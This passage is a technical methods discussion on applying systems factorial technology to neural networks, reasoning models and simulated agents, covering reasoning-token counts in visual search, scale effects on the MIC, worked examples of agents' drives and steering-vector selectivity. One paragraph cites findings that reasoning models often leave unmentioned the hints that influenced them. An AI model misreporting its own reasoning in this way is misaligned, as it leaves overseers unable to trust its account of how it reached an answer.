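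Early-exit networks have classifiers at intermediate layers, so an easy image can get an answer before it reaches the last layer. Kumbhar and colleagues used a network with 15 layers and seven exits. They compared its accuracy at each exit with that of people who had to respond at a beep 200 to 1,000 milliseconds after an image appeared. With suitable noise added to the images, accuracy rose with processing time in a similar way for both. But the researchers aligned the two time scales by eye and set the response times themselves. For SFT, the network would have to stop when its own confidence was high enough. The SIC would then be informative at only six of the seven exits, since every trial has a response by the last one.

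Recurrent networks can provide more time points because they apply the same layers repeatedly. Goetschalckx, Govindarajan and colleagues (2023), in *Computing a human-like reaction time metric from stable recurrent vision models*, trained networks that ran for 40 cycles, or 80 in one task. Their time measure was the area under a curve showing the network's uncertainty at each cycle. When the task was to judge whether two dots lay on the same object, moving the dots farther apart increased this area, and it also slows people's responses.

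If uncertainty stayed at 1 until the decision and then fell to 0, the area under the uncertainty curve would equal the decision time. When uncertainty falls gradually, the area mixes early and late evidence, and the SIC predictions do not apply because they concern when a process finishes. An experimenter could instead record the first cycle at which uncertainty drops below a threshold, and check that the result holds for several thresholds.

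The same problem affects a more recent network. Butkus, Garzón Gupta and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time*, trained 1,273 recurrent networks to classify images while penalising them for using more features per layer, more layers or more cycles. For each image, the adaptive version assigns a weight to each of its five cycles and outputs the weighted mixture of their predictions. "Time used" is the weighted average of the cycle numbers.

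Across 10,000 images, time used correlated with human reaction time at 0.299, and at 0.258 after controlling for how much people disagreed about the image. The researchers had not trained the networks on human data, so this is some evidence that the measure reflects real differences in difficulty. However, the networks always run all five cycles, so time used measures how much the answer relies on later cycles rather than when processing stops. Butkus and colleagues suggest extending the method by converting the weights into early stopping.

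The measure also responds weakly to difficulty. Covering 20 per cent of each image reduced accuracy from 87.2 to 67.7 per cent but only raised time used from 2.73 to 2.87 cycles. SFT would need a factor with a much larger effect on time used.

### Steps before commitment

An agent in a simulated world runs a forward pass at every step, so an experimenter can count the steps before the agent commits to an option, for example by entering one arm of a maze. This count includes travel, which adds to base time, and the agent may have chosen several steps before its path shows which option it chose. If distance or obstacles depend on the factors, base time will differ between conditions and change the MIC.

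A better design is a choice point where the agent can wait and keep observing. The time measure is then the number of steps it waits. This works only if the observations are noisy enough for waiting to improve the choice, and if training discouraged waiting enough that the agent does not always wait as long as possible.

### Reasoning tokens in visual search

A reasoning model is a language model that writes intermediate text before its answer. Each token of this text, which is a word or part of a word, takes another forward pass. The number of reasoning tokens therefore equals the number of passes the model made before it answered.

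Much of the current interest in this measure comes from a 2025 study by Andrea de Varda and colleagues at MIT. According to MIT News, the study's main finding was that the problems that require the most processing from reasoning models also take people the most time.

Wick (2026), in *Do vision-language models search like humans?*, applied the measure to visual search. The model had to say whether a display of 4, 8, 16 or 32 letters contained a red T. In feature search the other letters were black Ts, so colour alone identified the target. In conjunction search the other letters were red Ls and black Ts, so the model needed both colour and shape. In a further experiment the target was a black T among black Ls. The table shows how much each additional letter added for two of the models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, and for people in an earlier study of conjunction search.

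| Search | GPT-5.5 (tokens per item) | Claude Opus 4.8 (tokens per item) | People (ms per item) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction, target present | 4.98 | 0.90 | 9.2 |
| Conjunction, target absent | 2.94 | 0.07 | 25.7 |
| T among Ls, target present | 3.8 | About 0 | No data |
| T among Ls, target absent | 12.5 | About 0 | No data |

In feature search, no model used more than 0.5 extra tokens per item. In conjunction search, GPT-5.5 used 4.98 extra tokens per item (95 per cent confidence interval 3.91 to 6.06), a clear increase.

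People's times rise more steeply when the target is absent, because they check more of the display before answering "no". In conjunction search, both models showed the reverse. Wick suggests that the models may not search exhaustively, or that they may spend tokens confirming a target they have found and stop early when the answer is "no". But the reversal is not general to GPT-5.5's searches, because it showed the human pattern when looking for a T among Ls, with a slope more than three times as steep when the target was absent.

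Claude Opus 4.8, running in a mode that lets the model determine how much reasoning to produce, used a median of only about five tokens per trial in conjunction search but was 98 per cent accurate with 32 letters. Most of the work must have happened within forward passes, and the token count does not show how much work each pass involves. A low count also does not mean the task was easy. When the model had to confirm that no tilted bar was present among vertical ones, it still used almost no reasoning and was right on only 51 of 100 trials. GPT-5.5 was right on all 100, using a median of 241 tokens, compared with 69 when the roles of the bars were reversed.

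A count this close to its minimum would give a nearly flat SIC whatever the architecture, as a single forward pass would. Wick proposes giving models matched, fixed reasoning budgets. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) points out that a requested budget controls actual use only indirectly, so the experimenter should record the tokens used. A budget that the model used up on every trial would also remove the variation that SFT needs.

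### What a factorial design would add

The slope of 4.98 tokens per item does not show that GPT-5.5 examined the letters one at a time, because parallel channels with shared capacity can also produce a rising line. Wick treats such a line as the signature of serial search, but acknowledges that a model may write more about a busier image.

A double factorial experiment would show two letters in each of the four critical conditions and vary how hard each letter is to identify. If both letters are Ts and the model has to say whether there is any T, all five arrangements remain possible. Because all four displays contain the same number of letters, a tendency to write more about busier images could not produce the differences between them.

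Blurring the letters may not be a suitable factor. Wick blurred entire displays to test whether the extra tokens came from reading small letters. With 32 letters, GPT-5.5 used the fewest tokens at intermediate levels of blur, and sharp letters took at least as many tokens as mildly blurred ones. Mild blur could therefore be the faster level, so pilot trials would be needed to check.

The experiment would also need more trials. Wick ran 25 for each combination of condition, set size and target presence, which is enough to estimate a slope. But with 25 trials per condition, an SIC would have to reach about 0.49 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. Several hundred trials are much easier to collect from a model than from a person, because each can be a separate request with no practice or fatigue carried over from earlier ones.

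### Whether tokens track the computation

Elapsed time adds little information to a token count. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks* (2026), response time had an almost perfect linear relationship with output length when the model reasoned before answering. When it did not reason first, some short responses still took a long time. It is harder to determine whether the model needed those tokens to reach its answer.

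Several findings suggest that a model often does not need all of its reasoning tokens. *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) reports that models use 5 to 20 times more computation than necessary on simple tasks, mainly because they repeatedly check answers and explore alternatives. Tokens written after the answer is settled are base time. They do little harm if their number has the same distribution in all four conditions, but a model may check its answer more often when the letters are hard to read. One remedy is to cut the reasoning off at successive points, ask for an answer at each, and count only the tokens before the answer stops changing.

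The text may also misrepresent how the model reached its answer. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* cites work by Chen and colleagues in which reasoning models usually did not mention the hints that had influenced them. Yueqing Hu has raised the concern that the text may help the model produce later tokens without faithfully representing its computation.

SFT requires the number of tokens to track processing, which it can do even if the tokens' content is misleading. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) offers some evidence that the number does track processing. In arithmetic, carrying a digit makes a problem harder, and the size of this effect depends on how the problem is presented. The carry effect on models' token counts changed with presentation in the same way as the effect on people, and the match was closer in larger models. Scaffolding that depended only on a crude feature, such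 as the length of the question, would not explain this pattern.

The clearest evidence comes from models that write the position of each object as they count. Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, found that when the vision-language model Molmo-7B wrote an object's coordinates, its attention focused on that object. Replacing the attention pattern for one object with the pattern for another made the model more likely to write the second object's coordinates and continue counting from there. In this case the written sequence follows a serial process inside the model. But coordinates probably take about as many tokens for a faint object as for a clear one, so a token count would not reflect how hard each object was to find.

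### Human and model effort in abductive reasoning

Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, compared token counts with human response times on 160 problems that required choosing the best explanation. Each problem gave the beginning and end of a short story and two accounts of what happened in between. The 120 human participants each answered 40 problems.

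After controlling for problem length, token counts correlated with human times for all seven reasoning models, with correlations from 0.229 for Qwen3-32B to 0.552 for GPT-OSS-120B. GPT-OSS-120B's token counts accounted for about 30 per cent of the variation in human times between problems, or 35 per cent of the variation that was explainable given the noise in those times. Token counts from DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, also correlated with human times (0.197) when it was prompted to think step by step.

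These results suggest that token counts tend to rise with difficulty, but they do not establish the scale that SFT requires. Arthur used the logarithms of both quantities. If tokens grew with the square or square root of processing time, the logarithms would still form a straight line, so the correlations would be equally strong, but the MIC could be quite different.

### How a change of scale affects the contrasts

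Suppose the experimenter records g(T) instead of the processing time T, where g is any strictly increasing function, the same in all four conditions. A trial has g(T) above g(t) exactly when it has T above t, so each survivor function takes the same values at relabelled times. With SIC_g for the contrast on the new scale:

SIC_g(g(t)) = SIC(t)

As when people hurry the key press after a slow decision, the heights of the SIC stay the same but the widths of its parts change. D+, D−, the ordering of the four survivor functions and the values of the capacity coefficients also stay the same. If g is smooth, the new MIC is:

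MIC_g = ∫ g′(t)·SIC(t) dt

The slope g′(t) acts as a weight. It cannot change the sign of the MIC for parallel processing or make a serial OR curve nonzero, but it can make the two areas of a serial AND curve unequal. Compressing long times gives more weight to the early negative part, and stretching them gives more weight to the later positive part.

The logarithm shows how this works. With the worked example's exponential rates of 2 per second for Low and 4 for High, and γ for Euler's constant (about 0.577), the mean natural logarithm of a serial AND response time is:

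- LL: 1 − γ − ln 2
- LH and HL: −γ
- HH: 1 − γ − ln 4

The double difference is 2 − 3·ln 2, or about −0.08. The table compares all five arrangements on three scales, with time in seconds and a coactive threshold of three counts.

| Arrangement | MIC of time | MIC of log time | MIC of squared time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel OR | +0.042 | +0.118 | +0.045 |
| Parallel AND | −0.042 | −0.118 | −0.045 |
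| Serial OR | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Serial AND | 0 | −0.079 | +0.125 |
| Coactive | +0.125 | +0.118 | +0.271 |

On the squared scale, serial AND has an early dip and a positive MIC, so an experimenter with enough trials would call it coactive. The reverse error can occur on the scale −1/t, which is strictly increasing. For a coactive system with a threshold of three counts, the mean of 1/T is half the pooled rate. This mean is therefore 2 for LL, 3 for each mixed condition and 4 for HH, so the MIC is zero and the coactive system has the serial AND pattern.

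Serial AND and coactive processing are hard to separate unless the measure is proportional to processing time. A constant offset doesn't matter because it cancels in the double difference.

The choice between tokens and seconds can change the MIC. *Large Language Models and their Awareness of Mechanics and Spatial Geometry* (2026) describes response time as almost proportional to the number of tokens, but notes that the model also slows down as the text grows. Suppose the first token takes 20 milliseconds and each later one takes 0.01 milliseconds longer than the one before. The time for N tokens is then about 20N + 0.005N² milliseconds. If a model checks two letters in series, and making either one harder adds an average of 100 tokens, the MIC is zero in tokens but 2 × 0.005 × 100 × 100, or +100 milliseconds, in elapsed time.

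An experimenter can calibrate the measure by making the model process the items in series, for example by showing it the second letter only after it has reported on the first. If the MIC is not zero in this condition, the experimenter can look for a scale that makes it zero and use that scale in the main experiment. This assumes that a token represents the same amount of processing in the calibration and the main experiment.

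No single change of scale can correct a measure that sometimes falls as the work increases. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* cites a finding by Shojaee and colleagues that reasoning effort collapses when problems become hard enough. If a factor's Low level made problems that hard, the survivor functions could be in the wrong order, which the standard check might detect.

### Coarse counts

A coarse time measure gives the correct height of the SIC at a few points and no values between them. In the three-count coactive example, the early dip ends at about 340 milliseconds. If each recurrent cycle took 500 milliseconds, the first point on the curve would already be positive, at +0.068, and the coactive system would look like a parallel OR system. Token counts in the hundreds avoid this problem, but counts of three to five do not.

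Coarse counts also produce many ties, but the formula for testing D+ and D− assumes there are none, so its p-values tend to be too large. An alternative is to shuffle the condition labels many times, recalculate D+ and D− each time, and count how often the shuffled values are at least as large as the observed ones.

Limits on length remove information from the upper end of the distribution. In *Learning from Supervision with Semantic and Episodic Memory* (2025), models had to finish within 8,192 tokens. On some data sets, GPT-OSS reached the limit more often than Qwen3-Thinking, even though it used far fewer tokens on average, because it sometimes got stuck in a loop. The experimenter should treat trials that reach the limit as unfinished at that point, as with people who give up. But a model stuck in a loop is no longer making progress, so the experimenter should also report how often loops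 occur in each condition.

### Agents that always give the same response

A trained network without internal noise gives essentially the same output whenever it receives the same input. A language model's output usually varies between runs because the software chooses each token at random according to the model's probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how much the choices vary, and at temperature zero the software always takes the most probable token. Running one prompt 400 times would then give 400 copies of the same count, which the D+ and D− test would wrongly treat as independent trials.

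Sampling at a higher temperature restores the variation. In Arthur's data, the standard deviation of token counts for a typical problem at the recommended temperatures was roughly 20 per cent of the mean for DeepSeek-R1, 29 per cent for Qwen3-32B and 44 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B. These counts vary much less than the exponential times in the worked example, so an SIC based on them might need far fewer trials. At temperature 2, GPT-OSS-20B varied so much that its correlation with human times did not settle within 25 runs. Arthur averaged the runs for each problem to reduce noise, but an SFT analysis must keep them separate because the SIC depends on their distribution.

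Another source of variation is internal noise, which Butkus and colleagues left on during testing. Using many different items, each in all four conditions, also adds variation. Some items will be harder for both channels, but this is no more of a problem than drowsiness in people.

Running a deterministic agent on the same item in all four conditions can produce the single-trial curves described earlier. For people these curves are hypothetical, because a person cannot repeat a trial in exactly the same state with only the brightness changed. The experimenter still needs many items, because a small change to a prompt can change the agent's reasoning and alter its length for reasons unrelated to the factors.

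## Testing how an agent's drives are combined

Searches of preprint archives, PubMed and the web in several wordings found no published SIC analysis of an artificial network or agent. The closest work is Wick's study of visual search, which measured how reasoning tokens rise with the number of items. It did not use two factors that each act on a different process, which SFT requires. Applying SFT to an agent's drives is therefore untested, and the argument for it is based on how the method works, with support from experiments on related questions.

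### From drives to models

A drive is an internal influence that favours particular outcomes and that an experimenter can strengthen or weaken separately from others. Suppose a simulated agent sits in a shelter with one gauge for its energy and one for its water. At each step it either waits or leaves for a site that supplies both food and water. The trip is risky, so the agent does not leave at once. It has a drive towards food and a drive towards water, each of which grows stronger as the corresponding gauge falls.

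Leaving is the response, and the number of steps spent waiting is the time measure. Each drive is a channel. High means a strong drive, and therefore a gauge that is nearly empty. The five arrangements then become five hypotheses about the agent:

| Hypothesis | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| Either drive can trigger leaving by itself | Parallel OR |
| Both drives operate at once, and both must favour leaving | Parallel AND |
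| The agent consults only one drive per decision | Serial OR |
| The agent consults one drive, then the other, and both must favour leaving | Serial AND |
| The agent adds the drives' strengths and compares the total with one threshold | Coactive |

All five agents would leave the shelter in the end, so their choices alone would not tell them apart.

### A worked example in steps

Suppose that at each step a drive fires with probability 0.1 if it is weak and 0.2 if it is strong, independently of the other drive. The SIC at step 3 takes a few lines:

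1. A weak drive has not fired by step 3 with probability 0.9³ = 0.729.
2. A strong drive has not fired by then with probability 0.8³ = 0.512.
3. The effect of weakening a drive is the difference, 0.217.
4. If either drive can trigger leaving, the SIC is 0.217² = +0.047.
5. If both must fire, the SIC is −0.047.

For the coactive agent, a single counter adds the two probabilities. It gains a count with probability 0.2 per step when both drives are weak, 0.3 when one is strong and 0.4 when both are. The agent leaves at the second count. If p is the probability of a count, the agent is still waiting after t steps with probability:

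S(t) = (1 − p)^t + t·p·(1 − p)^(t − 1)

At step 3 this gives 0.896 for LL, 0.784 for each mixed condition and 0.648 for HH, so the SIC is −0.024. By step 5 it rises to +0.018. If both drives could add a count in the same step, instead of only one, the SIC would still go from negative to positive, with values of −0.014 at step 3 and +0.026 at step 5.

| Arrangement | SIC at step 3 | Step 5 | Step 10 | Step 30 | MIC (steps) |
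|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel OR | +0.047 | +0.069 | +0.058 | +0.002 | +0.90 |
| Parallel AND | −0.047 | −0.069 | −0.058 | −0.002 | −0.90 |
| Serial OR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Serial AND | −0.024 | −0.051 | −0.068 | +0.027 | 0 |
| Coactive | −0.024 | +0.018 | +0.124 | +0.010 | +1.67 |

The coactive and serial AND agents have the same SIC at step 3, so only the later steps can separate them. The early dip is also shallow. By the formula for D−, the peak of the parallel OR curve reaches significance at about 1,140 runs per condition, but an observed dip of 0.024 takes about 10,400. A small simulated agent could complete that many runs, but no human participant could.

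An agent may have a third drive that the experimenter does not vary. If any of the three can trigger leaving, the SIC for the first two is multiplied by the probability that the third has not yet fired. A third drive that fires with probability 0.2 per step would reduce the parallel OR value at step 3 from 0.047 to 0.024 without changing its sign. Varying all three drives requires eight conditions and the higher-order contrast that Zhang and Dzhafarov define.

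### Agents without memory

The two AND predictions assume that the agent remembers that one drive has fired until the other fires. Many simple agents have no memory from one step to the next. If such an agent leaves only when both drives fire in the same step, it leaves with probability 0.01 per step in the LL condition, 0.02 in the mixed conditions and 0.04 in the HH condition. The SIC is negative until about step 48 and positive afterwards, and the MIC is +25 steps. This is the coactive pattern, although the agent follows an AND rule and does not add the drives together.

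Serial OR processing has a similar problem. If the agent picks one drive at random at every step, instead of once per decision, its chance of leaving is 0.10, 0.15 or 0.20 per step. The SIC is then never negative and the MIC is +1.67, so the agent appears to be processing the drives in a parallel race.

An experimenter can detect the lack of memory from the survivor functions. When the gauges do not change during a run, a memoryless agent has the same chance of leaving at every step, so the logarithm of S(t) falls in a straight line in all four conditions. For such an agent, the experimenter should compare the four leaving probabilities with specific rules, such as adding or multiplying the drives, instead of using the five standard predictions.

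### A protocol

An experiment on a trained agent could go as follows:

1. Choose two strengths for each drive in pilot runs. The agent should leave on nearly every run, but clearly sooner when the drive is strong.
2. Build calibration agents whose arrangement is known, and check that the analysis identifies them.
3. Check that each manipulation changes only its own drive in the trained agent.
4. Run the four conditions thousands of times each, with different random seeds, and add runs in which only one drive is active.
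5. Calculate the SIC for each trained agent separately, then repeat the experiment on agents trained from other seeds.

The calibration agents should have the same gauges, actions and time limits as the trained agent. At least some of them should be neural networks, because a hand-written rule may be easier to diagnose than a network. It is safer to build these networks with a separate module for each drive, no connections between the modules and a fixed rule for combining their outputs than to train them to imitate a race agent's behaviour. A network trained by imitation could reproduce the waiting times with different internal processing, so the experimenter would not know its true arrangement.

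Calibration also catches programming errors. For instance, *The Abelian group structure of full factorial designs* (2026) states the predictions for cumulative distribution functions, so every sign is the reverse of the SIC's. A program that mixed up the two conventions would report a race as parallel AND, and testing it on an agent built as a race would reveal the error.

Changing the random seed between runs of an agent supplies the variation that a person shows from trial to trial. Training with a new seed produces a different agent, which corresponds to a different participant. Thousands of runs of one agent therefore do not show whether another agent, trained the same way from a different seed, would combine its drives in the same way.

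If each of an agent's drives has its own source of randomness, the experimenter can also reuse one run's random numbers in all four conditions. Each set of four runs must then match one of the single-trial patterns described earlier. In a race, for example, one of the mixed runs must end at the same step as the HH run. These patterns do not apply if the randomness enters only when the agent selects its action. Reusing random numbers also makes the four samples dependent, so the standard D+ and D− test needs separate seeds.

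A frozen agent that starts every run afresh cannot learn which combinations of gauge readings are common in the experiment, so the trial types don't need to be balanced. Balance in training does matter, because if energy and water always ran down together there, the agent may have learned to treat a low reading on one gauge as evidence about the other.

The runs with one drive active allow a further test of pooling, using the race inequality. Ghosh and Butler (2026) review its use for combined sights and sounds in *Normative and neural network models of multisensory integration*. With one strong drive and the other switched off, the coactive agent leaves by step 3 on 10.4 per cent of runs, so a race could reach at most 20.8 per cent with both drives strong. The agent reaches 35.2 per cent, well above that bound. Ghosh and Butler also describe a stricter bound for independent channels, which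 subtracts the product of the two proportions and lowers the limit to 19.7 per cent. As with people, drives that speed each other up could also exceed the bound.

### Whether an experimenter can vary one drive at a time

Changing a gauge is the easiest way to vary a drive, but a low water reading might also weaken the drive towards food. Another way is to change the agent's internal activity and leave the gauges alone. Recent work has found mixed results on how well this can change one drive without affecting others.

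Removing individual units rarely weakens one process without affecting others. In *A Neural Model for Word Repetition*, Dager, Sobczyk and colleagues (2025) trained a network to repeat words, then disabled its 128 recurrent units one at a time to test whether it had developed separate routes for familiar and invented words, as psychologists propose for people. Some units mattered more for invented words, but none mattered more for real ones. Disabling one particular unit raised errors to as much as 80 per cent on both, because the network stopped producing each word too early. An experimenter who disabled that unit to weaken one route would also have weakened the other.

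The separation may exist in combinations of units instead. In *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026) looked for subspaces, which are sets of directions in a network's activity that can each involve every unit. They studied recurrent networks trained on 11 cognitive tasks, focusing on two that share no computation: responding in the opposite direction to a stimulus, and reporting the stronger of two stimuli. They set the activity in one subspace to zero throughout a trial and measured accuracy on both tasks. A double dissociation occurs when removing one subspace harms only the first task and removing the other harms only the second.

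| Method of separating the tasks | Index of double dissociation in networks with tanh units |
|---|---|
| Individual units, chosen by how much they varied in each task | 0.00 |
| Individual units, chosen by a trained search | 0.08 |
| Subspaces at right angles | 0.37 |
| Subspaces at any angle | 0.47 |

Tanh units respond smoothly and level off at both ends. In networks with softplus units instead, every method gave an index between 0.59 and 0.73. The result makes selective manipulation of drives plausible, but it falls short of what SFT needs in two ways. Saha and colleagues switched subspaces off completely, whereas SFT needs a weaker and a stronger level of a drive that stays active. An experimenter could try multiplying the activity in a subspace by 0.5 or 1.5 instead of zero. The two tasks also ran on separate trials, but SFT needs both drives to operate on the same decision. For vision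 and language models, Saha and colleagues tested the subspaces by finding similar images or sentences, and did not remove them to observe the effect on behaviour.

Researchers can promote a trait to a chosen degree by adding more or less of a steering vector, which is a direction in a model's activity. *ORBIT* (2026) reports that the directions for different traits can overlap. In one layer, the cosine of the angle between "casual" and "empathetic" was 0.46, so each unit of the casual vector also moved the activity 0.46 units in the empathetic direction. "Concise" and "expert" had a cosine of −0.45, so promoting one worked against the other. An SFT experiment on either pair would violate selective influence.

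*Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering* (2026) is more encouraging. It finds that adding vectors for several attributes works reliably when each has the right layer and strength, and works better when the vectors are nearly perpendicular. But one of its attributes is conciseness, and if time is measured in reasoning tokens, a vector that makes the model write less will lower the count even if the decision is no faster.

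The geometry of a vector also predicts its effect poorly. Across 50 behaviours, *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relation between how far apart the positive and negative examples were in the model's activity and how well the resulting vector worked. The experimenter should therefore set High and Low by their measured effect on waiting time.

*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) found that applying two vectors at once reduced the expression of the traits by at least 15 per cent, and that one trait often dominated. Each vector may have disturbed the other's trait. Alternatively, each may have affected only its own trait, and the model may then have combined the traits in a way that favoured one of them. Output alone cannot separate these explanations, because doing so would require knowing the combination rule, which SFT is meant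 to infer.

The experimenter therefore needs a measure of each drive inside the agent. One option is to train a simple readout on runs where only the food drive varies, so that it estimates that drive's strength from the agent's activity. The readout's values should then have the same distribution whether the water drive is weak or strong. In a race, the faster drive ends the run, so the experimenter can't see when the slower one would have fired. With a software agent, unlike a human subject, the experimenter can block the action, let the agent keep running, and record when each drive crosses its threshold. This method works only if the readout tracks the drive itself rather than something that usually accompanies it.

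Even a perfect readout would find separate drives only before the point where the agent combines them. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) found 11 channels that tracked the location of a piece of cheese, and could redirect the agent by changing a single activation. They describe the network's goals as redundant and distributed, so weakening one channel might leave the drive intact. A strong change to one activation might also override several drives at once.

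On this evidence, small recurrent agents whose internals are fully accessible are the best place to begin. Experimenters cannot yet assume that steering in large language models is selective, but they could search for a pair of traits that passes the check.

### Opposed drives

Two drives may favour different acts. Suppose the shelter also has a sensor for a predator outside, and the agent has a drive to stay while the sensor is active. A stronger drive to stay makes the agent leave later. High means the level that speeds up the response, so High for this drive must be the weaker level. If the experimenter labelled the stronger level High, the whole SIC would change sign.

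Once the labels are assigned, the existing models cover several kinds of opposition. If the drive to stay blocks the exit until that drive subsides, the agent leaves once both the block has lifted and the drive towards water has fired, which is parallel AND. A block that lifts with probability 0.1 per step when strong and 0.2 when weak gives the same −0.047 at step 3 as before.

The agent could instead subtract one drive from the other. Suppose the drive towards water adds 0.3 or 0.4 to the chance of a count, the drive to stay subtracts 0.2 or 0.1, and the agent leaves at the second count. The chance of a count is then 0.1 for LL, 0.2 for the mixed conditions and 0.3 for HH. The SIC is −0.036 at step 3 and +0.134 at step 10, and the MIC is positive, so subtraction before a threshold looks coactive.

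A third possibility is a race between different acts. The water drive makes the agent leave, the drive to stay makes it lock the door, and the agent does whichever act is triggered first. The time until either act occurs follows the parallel OR prediction, but the time until leaving does not, because it excludes runs that end with a locked door, which are more common when the drive to stay is strong. The experimenter therefore has to give the agent a visible way to commit to staying, since a decision to stay would otherwise look the same as continued waiting.

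The conflict contrast can provide a second test. Houpt and Little point out that a neutral stimulus can serve as its weak level of conflict.

### Why the contrast does not count goals

A coactive or race result does not establish whether an agent has one goal or two. One agent might have a single goal, staying alive, and use both gauges to estimate its danger. Each gauge adds 0.1 or 0.2 to the estimate, the estimate is the chance of a count, and the agent leaves at the second count. Another agent might have separate drives towards food and water that share a counter. Each drive adds 0.1 or 0.2 to the chance of a count, and this agent also leaves at the second count. The two agents have the same distribution of waiting times in all four conditions, so no number of runs could distinguish them.

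A race can also serve one goal. A building may have a smoke detector and a heat detector, either of which can set off the alarm, although both protect the people inside. Similarly, an agent with the single goal of staying alive could have one trigger for low energy and another for low water. The SIC can show whether the two influences are combined before or after a threshold, but not what either influence is for.

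Experiments on trained agents show the same ambiguity in choices. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach a coloured shape in a maze, then trained many of them to reach a different one. They tested the agents on pairs of objects, with 100 runs per pair. The value of the first goal's colour and shape persisted after the second stage of training, even when the second goal had neither feature. Yet for 89.7 per cent of the pairs left out of the fitting, a model that gave each object a single score correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often.

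Such agents would make a good test case. If an agent had learned to seek a black diamond and then a red cross, a red diamond would combine one feature from each goal. The experimenter could replace the red with a less valued colour, or the diamond with a less valued shape, and use Brown and Young's scores for individual features to choose the levels. The original agents have no reason to wait because they lose reward at every step. A version for SFT would need a place where waiting sometimes earns more reward. Even then, a coactive result would show only that colour and shape contribute to one total.

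Someone who wants to count goals could combine the SIC with other interventions, which could separate the one-goal agent from the two-drive agent even though their waiting times match. For example, the experimenter could offer a site that supplies water but shortens the agent's life. An agent whose only goal is staying alive should avoid the site, while a separate drive towards water would still favour it. The experimenter would have to confirm that the agent can predict the shorter life, because a one-goal agent that had never met such a site might go there by mistake.

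Removing a subspace could also help, but a double dissociation is not enough to show that an agent has two drives. If the experimenter removes the one-goal agent's information about water, it stops responding to thirst and still responds to hunger, just as a two-drive agent would after losing its drive towards water. The result would be more informative if the agent no longer sought water but could still use the water gauge for another task, such as reporting the level, because that would suggest the intervention had removed something other than perception.

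The reply is right that several interventions together can favour one specified model over another. Whether they can show how many goals an agent has depends partly on what counts as a goal. An agent that always trades food against water at one fixed rate makes the same choices as an agent that maximises a weighted total of the two. If the first agent also adds the two internally before applying any threshold, "two drives" and "one goal with two parts" may be two descriptions of the same agent.
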